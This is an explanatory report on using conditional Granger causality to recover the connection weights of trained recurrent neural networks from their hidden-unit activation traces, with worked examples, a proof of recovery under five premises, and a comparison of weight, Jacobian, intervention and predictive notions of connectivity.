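# Recovering the wiring of a trained recurrent network from its activity with multivariate Granger causality

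## Recurrent networks, activation traces and the question

A recurrent neural network is a mathematical model made of many simple, connected elements called hidden units. At each time step, every unit computes a new value from a weighted sum of the units' latest values plus any outside input. Because these values feed into the next step, earlier inputs can still affect the network. Engineers use recurrent networks for data that unfold in time, such as speech or sensor readings, and neuroscientists use them as models of circuits of real neurons.

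Granger causality is a statistical method for recorded signals, in which one signal Granger-causes another if its past improves the prediction of the other. In the multivariate form, the first signal's past must improve a prediction that already uses the past of every other recorded signal. Elvira (2026), in *From Granger causality to causal structure in dynamical systems*, traces the idea to the mathematician Norbert Wiener and its formal version to the economist Clive Granger. Elvira also warns that the name can mislead because the method detects predictive relations among measured signals, which need not be causal relations among the mechanisms that produce them.

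Someone who records the activity of every hidden unit in a recurrent network can run multivariate Granger causality on the recording and draw an arrow from one unit to another wherever the first unit's past improves the prediction of the second. Do these arrows match the network's wiring?

### The update rule

In its plain form, a recurrent network follows one line of arithmetic:

x(t+1) = W φ(x(t)) + B u(t) + noise

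The vector x(t) holds the activation values of all hidden units at step t, one number per unit. W is the square weight matrix, and its entry in row i and column j is the weight from unit j to unit i. A high value in unit j pushes unit i up at the next step if that weight is positive and down if it is negative. If the weight is zero, unit j has no direct effect on unit i. The inputs at step t are u(t), and the matrix B sets how strongly each input reaches each unit. The noise is a new random number for every unit at every step, though many artificial networks run without any.

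The network applies the function φ to each unit's value before applying the weights. A common choice is the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, an S-shaped curve that barely changes small values and flattens large ones (tanh(0.1) is 0.0997, tanh(2) is 0.96 and tanh(3) is 0.995). Such a function is called "saturating" because its output levels off as the unit's value grows, in this case never exceeding 1.

Simeon (2026), in *Recovering Sparse Neural Connectivity from Partial Measurements*, models small brain circuits with almost exactly this rule, except that a single term covers all the outside drive. Ghosh and Butler (2026), in *Normative and neural network models of multisensory integration*, apply φ last, to the whole weighted sum. This is mostly a difference in notation, since the weights are the same, but it means that a recording contains φ(x) in their model and x in Simeon's. Krause, Cook and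 colleagues (2022), in *Operative dimensions in unconstrained connectivity of recurrent neural networks*, use units that change more slowly. At each one-millisecond step, a unit keeps nine tenths of its old value and takes only a tenth from the weighted sum.

The weights usually come from training. A computer starts with random weights and runs the network on examples. It compares the network's output (another weighted sum of the units' values) with the desired output, shifts every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many times. Krause and colleagues trained networks of 100 noisy units this way on a two-choice task. Each network received two noisy sensory signals and a context input that marked one of them as relevant. Its output had to go one way if the relevant signal was positive on average and the other way if it was negative. Each trained network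 has a W with 10,000 entries, none of them chosen by a person.

### A network that stores a choice

Two units are enough to show how a network can hold on to a decision. Suppose each unit excites itself with weight 1 and inhibits the other with weight −1, and a single input u pushes the first unit up and the second down. Without noise, the rule becomes:

x₁(t+1) = tanh x₁(t) − tanh x₂(t) + u(t)

x₂(t+1) = tanh x₂(t) − tanh x₁(t) − u(t)

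Both units start at zero, and the network receives one pulse of u = 0.5 and no further input. The first unit goes through 0, 0.50, 0.92, 1.46, 1.79, 1.89 and 1.91, and settles at 1.915. The second goes through the same values with a minus sign. A pulse of −0.5 would have reversed the signs of both units. The pulse lasts one step, but the units' values still show its sign a thousand steps later.

Both resting places are stable states, meaning that the network stays there without input and returns after a small disturbance. A counter-pulse of −1 lowers the first unit to 0.92, but it then climbs back to 1.915. Only a counter-pulse larger than 1.915 flips the choice. The network can also rest with both units at zero, but this state is unstable because any small difference between the units doubles at the next step. Such a point, which attracts from some directions and repels in others, is called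 a saddle. It lies between the two stable states like a pass between two valleys. A network with several stable states is called multistable, or bistable if it has exactly two.

The memory depends on saturation. If tanh were replaced with a linear function, the 0.5 pulse would keep doubling. If the four weights were also reduced to a magnitude of 0.4, the pulse would die away. With weights of magnitude exactly 0.5, the linear network would hold the pulse, but it would hold any other value just as well, so noise would make the value drift. In *Learning Reveals Invisible Structure in Low-Rank RNNs*, Ger and Barak (2026) point out more generally that the flip-flop task, a standard exercise, requires bistability, which linear systems lack. Standard Granger analysis fits a linear model, so it is mismatched to networks of this sort.

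Trained networks develop similar arrangements. In *From Redundancy to Minimality* (2026), networks trained on flip-flop tasks with two and three memory channels have stable states for the stored values and saddles between them. In these tasks, a pulse of +1 or −1 writes a value that the network must keep until the next pulse. The two-unit network above would fail because a pulse of −1 cannot undo an earlier +1; training would have to strengthen the input weights or change W. In *Random matrix theory of sparse neuronal networks with heterogeneous timescales* (2025), networks learned to compare two cues separated by a delay. After the first cue, the network settles near one of two stable states, and the second cue moves it to one of four, one for each pair of cues.

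### Traces, and networks with gates

An activation trace is the recorded sequence of one hidden unit's values over time. The seven numbers above are the start of one. Recording N units for T steps gives a table with T rows and N columns, and the Granger analysis uses only this table. The table contains no weights, and it includes inputs only if the analyst adds them as extra columns.

Plain recurrent networks are hard to train on long sequences because the error signal tends to shrink toward zero or grow very large as it passes back through many steps. Two designs address this problem, the long short-term memory network (LSTM) of 1997 and the gated recurrent unit (GRU) of 2014. *Generalized Gated Recurrent Neural Networks for Nonlinear System Identification* (De Carli, Previtali and colleagues, 2026) presents their equations side by side. Both designs use gates, which are numbers between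 0 and 1 that multiply the values passing through them. The network recomputes each gate at every step from the inputs and the units' current values.

In a GRU each unit still has one value, h, and updates it as a blend:

h(t+1) = f · h(t) + (1 − f) · g

The candidate g is a new value, computed much as in a plain network, and the gate f sets how much of the old value is kept. With f fixed at 0.99, half of the old value remains after 69 steps. A second gate, the reset gate, scales the units' old values before they enter the candidate. *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder-Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation* (2014), which introduced the GRU, explains that a reset gate near 0 makes the unit ignore its past and start again from the current input. Each unit has its own gates, so some units learn to follow short-term patterns and others long-term ones.

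An LSTM unit has two values, a cell state c and an output h:

c(t+1) = f · c(t) + i · g

h(t+1) = o · tanh(c(t+1))

The gates f, i and o control what the cell keeps, takes in and lets out. Other units receive only the output, h. If the cell state is 2 and the output gate is at 0.05, the output is about 0.05, so the unit holds a large value while its output trace is nearly flat. *Neural Granger Causality* (2018) treats the cell state and the output together as the LSTM's full hidden state. That paper uses the LSTM to make predictions within a Granger test on other data, whereas here the network itself is being tested. In this report, the activation trace of an LSTM unit means the trace of its output. The cell state is a separate recording, which an analyst may not have.

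Gates also add recurrent weights between units. A plain network has one weight from unit j to unit i, while a GRU has three and an LSTM has four, one for each gate and one for the candidate. The simplest convention is to treat unit j as connected to unit i if any of these weights is nonzero.

### Why infer wiring that anyone can read

Anyone with the network's saved file can look up all of these weights, so inferring them from activation traces seems needlessly indirect.

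The best reason to test Granger causality on a trained recurrent network is that the network's saved weights give its true wiring. Neuroscientists apply the method to recordings from brains whose wiring they mostly do not know, so they have little to check a plausible-looking map against. Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, argues that the field should try its standard tools on artificial networks first. An experimenter can observe every unit and weight of such a network at once, under any condition, and can change any of them. Because the data are complete, researchers also cannot attribute what an analysis leaves unexplained to an unrecorded region or an unknown input, as they can with brain data.

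Lindsay's proposal is more ambitious than recovering wiring. Lindsay hopes that a tool will give an abstract account of how a network solves its task, but nobody knows the correct account, even for an artificial network. Lindsay sees this as an advantage, because knowing the answer beforehand may bias a researcher, and would judge a tool by whether its suggestions hold up in new experiments on the network. Recovered wiring is simpler to test, by comparing the arrows with W.

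Lindsay adds the condition that researchers check the method's assumptions before running it. An artificial network need not work like a brain to be a fair test, but its data must have the properties that the method requires. Recurrent networks usually run in discrete time steps, which suits Granger analysis well. However, most artificial networks have no internal noise, which is a problem because the method compares prediction errors, and a noiseless network may leave very little error to compare. An experimenter can add noise, but Lindsay, discussing a different analysis that measures the noise neurons share, expects that the way it is added would strongly affect the outcome. The same concern seems to apply to Granger analysis.

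The method's failure on an artificial network would probably carry over to brains better than its success would. If the method infers the wrong wiring from a complete, clean recording of every unit, it is hard to see why it would do better with a partial and noisy recording of neurons. Success under ideal conditions leaves open whether the method would still work when the recording is partial or noisy.

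Other analysts have traces but no weights. This is the usual situation in neuroscience, and it is why Simeon wants to estimate W from activity. Recording all the neurons at once remains difficult even in small circuits, such as those of the worm *C. elegans* or the zebrafish larva. Having traces without weights is rarer with artificial networks, because anyone who can log every hidden unit can usually get the weights too.

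Analysing the activity is also useful when the weights are available, because the size of a weight is a poor guide to how much the connection matters while the network is doing its task. In the two-unit network, the weight from the second unit to the first is always −1. When both units are near zero, raising the second by 0.1 lowers the first by about 0.1 at the next step. Once the network has settled with the second unit at −1.915, the same change lowers the first by only 0.009, because the second unit is on the flat part of its activation curve.

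Krause and colleagues found something comparable in whole trained networks. They broke W down into 100 component patterns and asked how many a network needed to keep its error on the two-choice task within four times the original. An example network needed 88 when they added patterns in order of size, but only 15 when they chose patterns by how much each one altered the network's step-by-step behaviour in the states it actually visited. Each pattern mixes many weights, so this does not identify single connections that a network could do without, but it does suggest that knowing W is far from enough to explain how a network works. Asadpour and Wong-Lin (2024), in *Can multivariate Granger causality detect directed connectivity*, hope that Granger analysis can help to make networks interpretable in this sense. In a small decision network, they recovered most of the known connections but missed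 some and detected others that did not exist.

*Quantitative relations among causality measures with applications to nonlinear pulse-output network reconstruction* (2021) distinguishes structural connectivity, which is physical, from causal connectivity in the Granger sense, which is statistical. In this report, a connection is a non-zero weight from one unit to another, and a link is a directed influence that the analysis infers from the traces. A link between two units with no direct connection is a spurious link, and a connection for which the analysis infers no link is a missed connection. If a weight has almost no effect during the task, an analysis that misses it is wrong about the wiring but may still give a fair picture of what the network was doing.

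## How conditional Granger causality is computed, and when it must succeed

Granger analysis turns the table of activation traces into a second table with one number for each ordered pair of units. To get there, the analyst fits a vector autoregression (VAR), a linear model that predicts every unit's value from the values of all units at earlier steps:

x(t) = A₁ x(t−1) + A₂ x(t−2) + … + Aₚ x(t−p) + e(t)

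The lag count p is the number of earlier steps the model uses. Each A is a square matrix whose entry in row i and column j sets how much a past value of unit j adds to the prediction for unit i. The residual e(t) is the part of x(t) that the model does not predict.

This is the full model, because every unit is in it. To measure the influence of unit j on unit i, the analyst also needs a reduced model, which predicts unit i from the past of every unit except j. The conditional Granger causality from j to i is the log ratio of the two error variances:

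F(j→i) = ln (error variance of unit i in the reduced model / error variance of unit i in the full model)

A value of zero means that unit j's past adds nothing to what the past of the other units, including unit i, provides. A value of 0.49 means that leaving unit j out makes the error variance 1.64 times as large. The exact value is never negative, since extra information cannot make the best possible prediction worse. Barrett, Barnett and Seth (2010) point out in *Multivariate Granger Causality and Generalized Variance* that for Gaussian (bell-curve) signals, F is exactly twice the transfer entropy, a measure of how much information passes from one signal to another. They use "multivariate" for influence between groups of signals and "conditional" for the correction for other signals, but many users call both "multivariate".

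### A chain of three units

The simpler pairwise analysis uses only the two units in question and ignores the rest. The difference matters in a chain in which unit 1 feeds unit 2 and unit 2 feeds unit 3. Suppose both weights are 0.8, no unit feeds itself, and every unit receives fresh noise of variance 1 at each step:

x₁(t) = e₁(t)

x₂(t) = 0.8 x₁(t−1) + e₂(t)

x₃(t) = 0.8 x₂(t−1) + e₃(t)

Unit 1 has variance 1, unit 2 has 0.64 + 1 = 1.64, and unit 3 has 0.64 × 1.64 + 1 = 2.0496. Unit 3's own past is useless for predicting it, because nothing in the chain lasts from one value of unit 3 to the next. A pairwise analysis of units 1 and 3 therefore starts with an error variance of 2.0496. Unit 1's value from two steps earlier has by then reached unit 3 by way of unit 2, and knowing it lowers the error variance to 1.64. The pairwise value from 1 to 3 is ln(2.0496/1.64) = 0.22, a spurious link.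 (It appears only if the model has at least two lags, since the signal takes two steps to arrive.)

Including unit 2 in both models removes the false link from unit 1 to unit 3. Unit 2's latest value contains everything unit 1 can contribute to predicting unit 3, so the error variance is 1 with or without unit 1, and F is ln 1 = 0. F stays above zero for the real connections, since leaving out unit 1 raises the error variance of unit 2 from 1 to 1.64, and leaving out unit 2 does the same for unit 3. The error variance of unit 3 rises no further because unit 1's past still partly predicts its activity.

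| Direction | Weight | Pairwise value | Conditional value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1→2 | 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 2→3 | 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.49 |
| 1→3 | 0 | 0.22 | 0 |
| 2→1, 3→2, 3→1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The pairwise analysis also makes the second connection look stronger than the first, although their weights are equal. An identity in Barrett and colleagues explains both errors. The conditional value from one source equals the value from all sources together minus the value from the others alone. For unit 3, the value from units 1 and 2 together is 0.72. Subtracting the 0.22 from unit 1 alone leaves 0.49 for unit 2 (after rounding), and subtracting the 0.72 from unit 2 alone leaves zero for unit 1.

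Pairwise analysis can also produce a false link when one unit drives two others with different delays. Ding, Chen and Bressler, in *Granger Causality*, simulated a five-unit network in which unit 1 drove unit 2 after two steps and unit 3 after three. Because each signal reached unit 2 one step earlier, pairwise analysis found a false link from unit 2 to unit 3. Conditional analysis removed it, along with the links between units connected only through other units, and the remaining map matched the simulated wiring.

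They saw the same thing in recordings from a macaque's cortex. A pairwise link from the primary somatosensory cortex to parietal area 7a stopped being significant after they conditioned on the neighbouring area 7b. This fits the anatomy, in which the somatosensory cortex projects to 7b and 7b to 7a, with no known direct path.

### Choosing the lags and fitting the full model

The analyst has to choose the number of lags, p, before fitting. A plain recurrent network computes each step from the one before, so if it is linear and every unit is in the table, one lag is exactly right. An analyst who does not know this must choose p from the data. Extra lags always shrink the residuals a little, if only by fitting chance patterns, so the usual criteria, the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), add a penalty for every coefficient to the log of the residuals'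 joint variance (the determinant of their covariance matrix). The analyst takes the p with the lowest total.

With N units and T time steps, each additional lag raises the penalty by 2N²/T under AIC and N² ln(T)/T under BIC. For three units and 1,000 steps, these increases are 0.018 and 0.062. A useless lag lowers the first term by about 0.009 on average by chance, so AIC will sometimes select one, while BIC almost never will. Ding and colleagues add that in large neural recordings AIC often keeps falling over the whole reasonable range of p, and that BIC may work better there.

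We can fit the full model by ordinary least squares, with one regression per unit and Np coefficients in each. Ding and colleagues show how to pool data from many repetitions of the same process, each as short as p + 1 steps, and they fitted their five-unit network from 500 runs of ten steps each. This is convenient for a recurrent network trained on a short task, because an experimenter can run it thousands of times.

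If the fitted model's residuals are still correlated from one step to the next, the model has missed some of the dynamics. A very high chosen p may also mean that a VAR is the wrong kind of model or that the data are not stationary, according to the documentation of the University of Sussex's *The MVGC Multivariate Granger Causality Matlab® Toolbox*, the most widely used software for this analysis.

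### Why a second regression biases the result

Estimating the reduced model by deleting unit j's column and rerunning the regression with the same p gives the wrong answer, even with unlimited data.

A two-unit network shows why the reduced model can need infinitely many lags when the full model needs only one. Suppose unit 2 keeps 0.9 of its value at each step and feeds unit 1 with weight 0.5, unit 1 feeds neither unit, and both receive noise of variance 1. Without unit 2's data, the analyst has to estimate its slowly changing activity from its effects on unit 1, and every past value of unit 1 improves the estimate a little. The best reduced model therefore has infinitely many lags, with coefficients that shrink toward zero but never reach it. Gutknecht and Barnett (2019) stress in *Sampling distribution for single-regression Granger causality estimators* that a full model with finitely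 many lags generally has a reduced model with infinitely many.

In this example the correct value of F from unit 2 to unit 1 is 0.43. A reduced model with one lag gives 0.54, about a quarter too high, because some of its prediction error comes from leaving out unit 1's earlier values rather than from leaving out unit 2. Two lags give 0.46 and three give 0.44. Adding lags to both models shrinks the bias, but it also gives the full model unnecessary coefficients, and estimating them makes the result noisier.

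Single-fit methods avoid the trade-off. The full model describes the whole process, so the error of the best reduced model can be calculated from the full model's coefficients without a second regression. The software described in *The MVGC multivariate Granger causality toolbox* (Barnett and Seth, 2014) converts the fitted coefficients into the covariances between all units at all relevant delays, then derives the reduced model from those. *Granger causality for state space models* (Barnett and Seth, 2015) presents a more direct method as the better default. This method treats the deleted unit as a hidden state and the remaining units as observations of it. The Kalman filter, a standard technique, gives the best running estimate of a hidden state, and the variance of its error settles at a value that solves a single equation (a discrete algebraic Riccati equation).

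For the two-unit network, the equation can be solved by hand. Unit 2 has variance 5.26, and estimating its current value from a long history of unit 1 leaves an error variance of 2.12. Unit 2 affects unit 1 with a weight of 0.5, so the error variance in predicting unit 1 is 1 + 0.5² × 2.12 = 1.53. The Granger causality is therefore ln 1.53 = 0.43, which is the correct value.

The state-space method also has an advantage when the recording has been filtered, skips time steps or contains measurement noise. Each of these turns a VAR into a process that needs infinitely many lags, even when every unit is recorded. Barnett and Seth simulated a weak influence (F = 0.02) in 10,000 runs of 1,000 steps each and passed the signals through increasingly heavy filters. Bias grew and detection worsened more slowly with a state-space model than with a VAR.

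In 2017, Stokes and Purdon argued that Granger estimates in neuroscience could be severely biased or erratic. Barnett, Barrett and Seth replied in *Solved problems and remaining challenges for Granger causality analysis in neuroscience* (2017) that the criticism applied to the two-regression method, which their software did not use. They reran the critics' three-unit example and found that a single fit consistently gave less bias and variance than two regressions, except in long recordings, where both methods did well.

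The bias is less damaging to a wiring map than the dispute suggests, because cutting off the lags distorts the strength of real links but does not create false ones. If unit j has no influence on unit i, the full model's equation for unit i does not contain unit j, so the reduced model needs no more lags than the full one and a second regression can fit it correctly. The better methods matter most for comparing link strengths and for finding weak links in short recordings.

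### Deciding which values are above zero

An estimate from a finite recording is practically never exactly zero, even when the true value is, so the analyst needs a threshold. If there is no influence and the analyst fitted two regressions, T times the estimate follows a chi-square distribution with p degrees of freedom. With one lag and 1,000 steps, the estimate then exceeds 0.0038 by chance in only 5% of cases. The real connections in the three-unit chain, at 0.49, are more than a hundred times higher. Some analysts instead use an F test, which Peters, Janzing and Schölkopf (2012) describe in *Causal Inference on Time Series using Structural Equation Models*. It compares the increase in squared error per deleted coefficient with the full model's remaining error.

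The chi-square rule does not apply to single-fit estimates. Gutknecht and Barnett derived the correct distribution for an analysis without conditioning. It depends on the coefficients of the process, and a gamma distribution approximates it closely. Shuffling the data avoids the need for a formula. Ding and colleagues shuffled the trial order separately for each recording site, which destroys any real influence between sites, and repeated the analysis 500 times to find the values expected by chance.

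A network of N units has N(N−1) possible links, which is 6 for the chain and 9,900 for a network of 100 units. At a 5% threshold, 100 unconnected units would produce about 495 spurious links. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which makes even one false link in the map unlikely. A less strict correction controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false links among those reported. *Adaptation to mis-pronounced speech*, which analyzed brain recordings with the MVGC toolbox, controlled this rate at 1%.

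A test with a strict threshold misses real connections. Suppose the weight between two units is 0.1, the noise has variance 1, and the other units don't help predict the source's value. The true F is then ln 1.01, or about 0.01. With 1,000 steps, T × F is about 10, which is above the single-test threshold of 3.84 but below the 21 required by a Bonferroni correction for 9,900 tests. With 10,000 steps, a weight of 0.046 would still pass only about half the time. Training rarely leaves a weight at exactly zero, so a trained network is likely to have many connections this weak or weaker.

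The procedure works very well under good conditions. Elvira simulated a linear chain of five units with forward weights of 0.6 and self-connections of 0.2, recorded 500 steps, and applied a Bonferroni correction. Over 500 repetitions, the analysis found every real connection, and 99% of the links it reported were real. When Elvira added measurement noise with a standard deviation of 2 to the recorded values, the analysis found only 38% of the connections. Traces logged from an artificial network have no measurement noise.

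The MVGC toolbox returns the results as an N-by-N table in which the row is the target and the column is the source. W has the same layout, so the analyst can compare the two cell by cell. The table's diagonal is empty because the method does not test a unit's influence on itself.

### Five premises that guarantee recovery

The chain came out right because it was a convenient case. More generally, the conditional analysis must recover the wiring of a network that satisfies five premises:

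1. **Linear dynamics.** Each unit's next value is a weighted sum of all units' present values plus noise, with no saturating function in between.
2. **Stationarity.** Means, variances and lagged covariances do not change over time. In a linear network this requires that disturbances die away (every eigenvalue of W is smaller than 1 in magnitude) and that the recording begins after the start-up phase.
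3. **Every driver recorded.** The table contains all the units and any outside input that is more than fresh, independent noise.
4. **Independent noise in every unit.** At each step every unit receives its own random number, with a variance above zero, unrelated to the past and to the other units' numbers. No unit's trace is then a combination of the others'.
5. **Recording at the network's own time step.** The table has one row for each update, with none skipped or averaged.

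Under these premises, the conditional Granger causality from unit j to unit i is zero exactly when the weight from j to i is zero.

The proof is short. By premises 1, 3 and 5, the next value of unit i is

xᵢ(t+1) = wᵢ₁ x₁(t) + wᵢ₂ x₂(t) + … + wᵢₙ xₙ(t) + eᵢ(t+1)

where n is the number of units and everything except the noise is in the table. By premise 4, nothing in the past helps to predict the noise. The best full prediction is therefore the weighted sum itself, and its error variance is that of the noise, σᵢ².

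If wᵢⱼ is zero, unit j does not appear in the sum, so the reduced model can make exactly the same prediction. The two error variances are then equal, and F = ln 1 = 0.

Now suppose that wᵢⱼ is not zero. The reduced model can reproduce every term except wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t), and for that one it has to guess xⱼ(t) from the other units' values up to and including step t. Let vⱼ be the error variance of the best such guess. The new noise eᵢ(t+1) is independent of everything up to step t, so the two errors simply add, and the reduced model's error variance is σᵢ² + wᵢⱼ² vⱼ. This gives an exact formula:

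F(j→i) = ln (1 + wᵢⱼ² vⱼ / σᵢ²)

It remains to show that vⱼ is not zero. The value xⱼ(t) contains the noise eⱼ(t), which entered unit j at step t and cannot reach another unit until the next step. By premise 4, eⱼ(t) is also unrelated to the noise that the other units received. The other traces up to step t therefore hold no information about eⱼ(t), so the guess cannot account for it, and vⱼ is at least σⱼ², which is above zero. This proves that F is above zero whenever the weight is nonzero.

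In the chain, vⱼ is 1 for both real connections, so the formula gives ln(1 + 0.64) = 0.49. In the two-unit network, vⱼ is 2.12, the variance that the Kalman filter left unexplained. The argument has not used premise 2, and Barrett and colleagues note that the theory doesn't need it. An analyst still does, because estimating an error variance from a single recording means averaging over time, which makes sense only if the variance stays the same. The noise premise can be loosened to let units share some of their noise, as long as no unit's noise is entirely predictable from the others'. Barnett and Seth make this weaker assumption when they require a "positive-definite" noise covariance matrix. They state the core of the result for any number of lags: F is zero exactly when the source's coefficients are zero at every lag.

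F indicates whether a connection exists, but little else about it. The formula squares the weight, so F doesn't distinguish excitatory from inhibitory connections. F also rises with noise in the source and falls with noise in the target, so ranking connections by F may not order them by weight. Under the five premises, the fitted matrix A₁ directly estimates W, including its signs, so the analyst can take the weights from A₁ and use F mainly to test which entries differ from zero.

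The VAR requires linearity, but Granger's idea does not. In *Double Machine Learning Based Structure Identification from Temporal Data*, Angelis, Quinzan and colleagues (2023) prove a counterpart for nonlinear systems. A series directly causes a target exactly when it Granger-causes that target, provided that the target's noise is additive and independent and that no effect runs backward in time or acts on the target within the same time step. Under their definition, a series Granger-causes the target if it changes the target's predicted distribution in any way, whereas the VAR method tests only whether the series reduces the error of a linear prediction. Testing for any such change requires learning the unknown function from data, which is much harder than fitting a VAR.

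A recurrent network easily meets the condition that no signal affects another within the same step, because it computes all its new values from the old ones. Coarser recordings can violate this condition. Peters and colleagues describe how, if one signal affects another within the same recorded step, each helps to predict the other, and the analysis finds links in both directions.

### Stated and unstated premises

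Stationarity is the assumption that users of Granger causality state most often. *Causal Inference for Unobservable Multivariate Outcomes, with Applications to Brain Effective Connectivity* (2026) lists it as a formal assumption and describes it as commonly adopted for resting-state brain scans. *Assessing the Skeletal Muscle Pump During Lower Limb Counterpressure*, a study of blood circulation, tested every signal for stationarity in two ways and transformed those that failed both tests. Its analysis was pairwise, so a third signal could account for any link it found.

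The toolbox documentation likewise warns about stationarity and about whether a VAR suits the data, which partly covers linearity. It suggests cutting a changing recording into short windows that are each roughly stationary, though this leaves less data per window. It has no comparable warning about missing drivers or the time step, but Elvira's fuller list of assumptions includes both. Barnett and colleagues also list outside influences and sampling rates among the unsolved problems.

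None of these lists includes noise in every unit as a premise. Theoretical papers include it as a technical condition, such as the positive-definite matrix in Barnett and Seth's proof, and the toolbox documentation uses the term "positive-definite" in a glossary of variable names. Elvira mentions a related condition, "sufficient excitation" of the dynamics, but only later and for a different class of models. *Adaptation to mis-pronounced speech* did check for collinearity, meaning signals that nearly duplicate combinations of other signals, which is how a lack of independent noise would show up in the data.

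Neuroscientists and economists can usually leave the premise unstated because their signals are noisy. For a trained recurrent network, it is the least safe of the five premises to assume. If the network runs without internal noise, σⱼ² is zero, so the proof no longer guarantees that vⱼ is above zero, and a real connection can get a score of zero.

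## Which connectivity is to be recovered

The word "connectivity" can refer to at least four properties of a recurrent network, and a map can match one of them while contradicting another. This already happens in a network of three units. Unit A receives a constant outside input of 3, unit C receives none, and both feed unit B:

x_B(t+1) = 2 tanh x_A(t) + 0.2 tanh x_C(t) + noise

The network has no other weights, and every unit receives fresh noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 at each step. Unit A therefore stays close to 3, where tanh is almost flat, and unit C stays close to 0, where tanh is steepest.

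### Four answers for the same two connections

A's connection to B has ten times the weight of C's. The weights correspond to what neuroscientists call structural or anatomical connectivity. In a brain, this means the synaptic contacts between neighbouring neurons and the fibre tracts between distant regions, according to the survey *Brain Connectivity Analysis*. The weights stay the same after training, whatever the units are doing.

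The Jacobian matrix gives the sensitivity of each unit's next value to each unit's present value at a given moment. In a plain recurrent network, its entry from unit j to unit i is the weight times the slope of φ at unit j's present value, or wᵢⱼ φ′(xⱼ). The slope of tanh is 1 at zero and only 0.0099 at 3. The entry for A is therefore 2 × 0.0099, or about 0.02, while the entry for C is 0.2, so C now has about ten times the influence of A.

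The Jacobian changes at every step because the slopes depend on the state. It also covers only one step, but *Time-Scale Coupling Between States and Parameters in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) multiplies the Jacobians of successive steps to obtain the influence over longer delays. If a network applies φ last, to the whole weighted sum, the relevant slope is the receiver's. *Simultaneously Determining Regional Heterogeneity and Connection Directionality from Neural Activity* (2025) uses a brain model of this kind, in which one region's influence on another is their structural connection times the receiving region's slope and a few further factors. In a GRU, the Jacobian is also convenient because it combines the three weights between two units into a single number.

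An experimenter can also intervene, either by cutting one connection or by silencing a unit, which removes all its outgoing connections. A feeds only B, so the two interventions are equivalent here. Cutting A's connection lowers B's average value by 1.99, while cutting C's leaves it unchanged, so A is again the important input by this standard.

That result depends on what replaces the missing signal. B's activity would hardly change if it received A's average output instead of zero. Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying causal influences*, measure a connection's strength by how far cutting it shifts the joint probability distribution of all the variables. When a target has only one cause, they require the strength to equal the mutual information between the two (how much each reveals about the other). A connection from a source that never varies then has zero strength,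 however large its weight.

The fourth candidate is predictive influence, which Granger causality measures. With noise this small, the formula for F in a linear network still works well if the Jacobian entry replaces the weight. It gives 0.04 for C and 0.0004 for A. A's value is far below the threshold of 0.0038 for a recording of 1,000 steps, so the analysis would probably miss this connection, although it has the larger weight.

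| Meaning of "connectivity" | A→B | C→B |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 2 | 0.2 |
| Jacobian entry | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| Change in B's average after a cut | −1.99 | 0 |
| Conditional Granger causality | 0.0004 | 0.04 |

Granger causality agrees with the Jacobian in this table, but the two can disagree. Suppose each of two signals always copies the other's last value. Each signal's next value then equals its own value from two steps earlier, so the other signal's past adds nothing to the prediction. The transfer entropy is zero in both directions, although changing either signal would change the other at the next step. Janzing and colleagues, who take the example from earlier work, argue that if the signals are binary, each connection should have a strength of 1 bit.

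Lizier and Prokopenko (2008), in *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect*, distinguish how much knowing the source helps to predict the target from how much changing the source alters the target. They measured both in a cellular automaton, a row of cells that each take the value 0 or 1 and update by a fixed rule from their own last value and those of their two neighbours. For the influence of each cell on its right-hand neighbour, the intervention measure averaged 0.523 bits. Transfer entropy, the predictive measure, averaged 0.193 bits, even after conditioning on the other neighbour.

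Much of the gap came from the pattern's background, where cells repeat a short cycle. A cell's own past predicts its next value there, so transfer entropy is close to zero, even though forcing a neighbour into a different state would have changed that value. Lizier and Prokopenko recommend first finding the causal sources, by intervention where possible, and then using transfer entropy to study what the system computes.

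Neuroscientists have two more terms for maps that come from activity. Functional connectivity is statistical dependence between the activity of different areas. Effective connectivity is the mechanism that generates the activity, expressed as interaction coefficients in a model. Usage is loose, though, and some authors use "effective connectivity" to mean the Jacobian.

### The dispute over what a Granger value means

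In 2017, Stokes and Purdon criticized Granger values not only for estimation bias but also for leaving out the dynamics of the receiving signal. Stokes had already derived this result in the 2015 doctoral thesis *Fundamental problems in Granger causality analysis of neuroscience data*, and found it especially troubling that the size of the receiver's response does not affect them.

This result is easy to reproduce in the two-unit network from the last section, where the Granger causality from unit 2 to unit 1 was 0.43. If unit 1, like unit 2, keeps 0.9 of its own value at each step, its variance rises from 2.3 to 71, but the Granger causality is still 0.43. Both the full and the reduced model include unit 1's past, so both can account for unit 1's effect on itself.

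Stokes and Purdon's own example involved oscillations and used a version of the measure that divides the Granger value among frequencies. Faes, Stramaglia and colleagues (2017), in *On the interpretability and computational reliability of frequency-domain Granger causality*, repeated the example with a sender that resonated at 50 Hz and a receiver that resonated at 10, 30 or 50 Hz. The Granger values were identical in all three cases. Stokes and Purdon argue that a measure that is unaffected by the receiver's oscillations cannot explain them, and that neuroscientists usually want to explain such effects.

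Faes and colleagues confirmed the result but considered it reasonable. In this example, a closely related measure gives the share of the receiver's power at each frequency that comes from the sender. Multiplying this share by the receiver's total power at that frequency gives the amount of power that comes from the sender, which, unlike the share, depends on the receiver's dynamics.

In a similar argument a few years earlier, Hu and colleagues objected that Granger values do not follow the sizes of the coefficients in the model that generated the data. Barrett and Barnett (2013), in *Granger causality is designed to measure effect, not mechanism*, replied that Granger values are not meant to. By "effect" they mean the reduction in prediction error, not the effect of cutting a connection. They noted that recording a signal in different units changes the coefficients but not the Granger value,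 so no single number can measure both mechanism and effect.

This argument is stronger for brains than for artificial networks. The scale of a brain recording depends on the equipment, so a measure that changed with it would be awkward. But a hidden unit's scale is part of the network, because tanh strongly compresses a value of 3 and barely changes a value of 0.3. Rescaling the unit changes what it does, so the size of its weights is meaningful.

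Hu and colleagues also objected that one signal's Granger influence on another can be zero even when the corresponding coefficient is non-zero. This happens when the first signal receives no noise of its own and the second signal's past determines it completely. Barrett and Barnett answered that such a signal has no independent influence, so zero is the right value. That is consistent with their definition, but anyone trying to recover wiring would count the zero as a missed connection.

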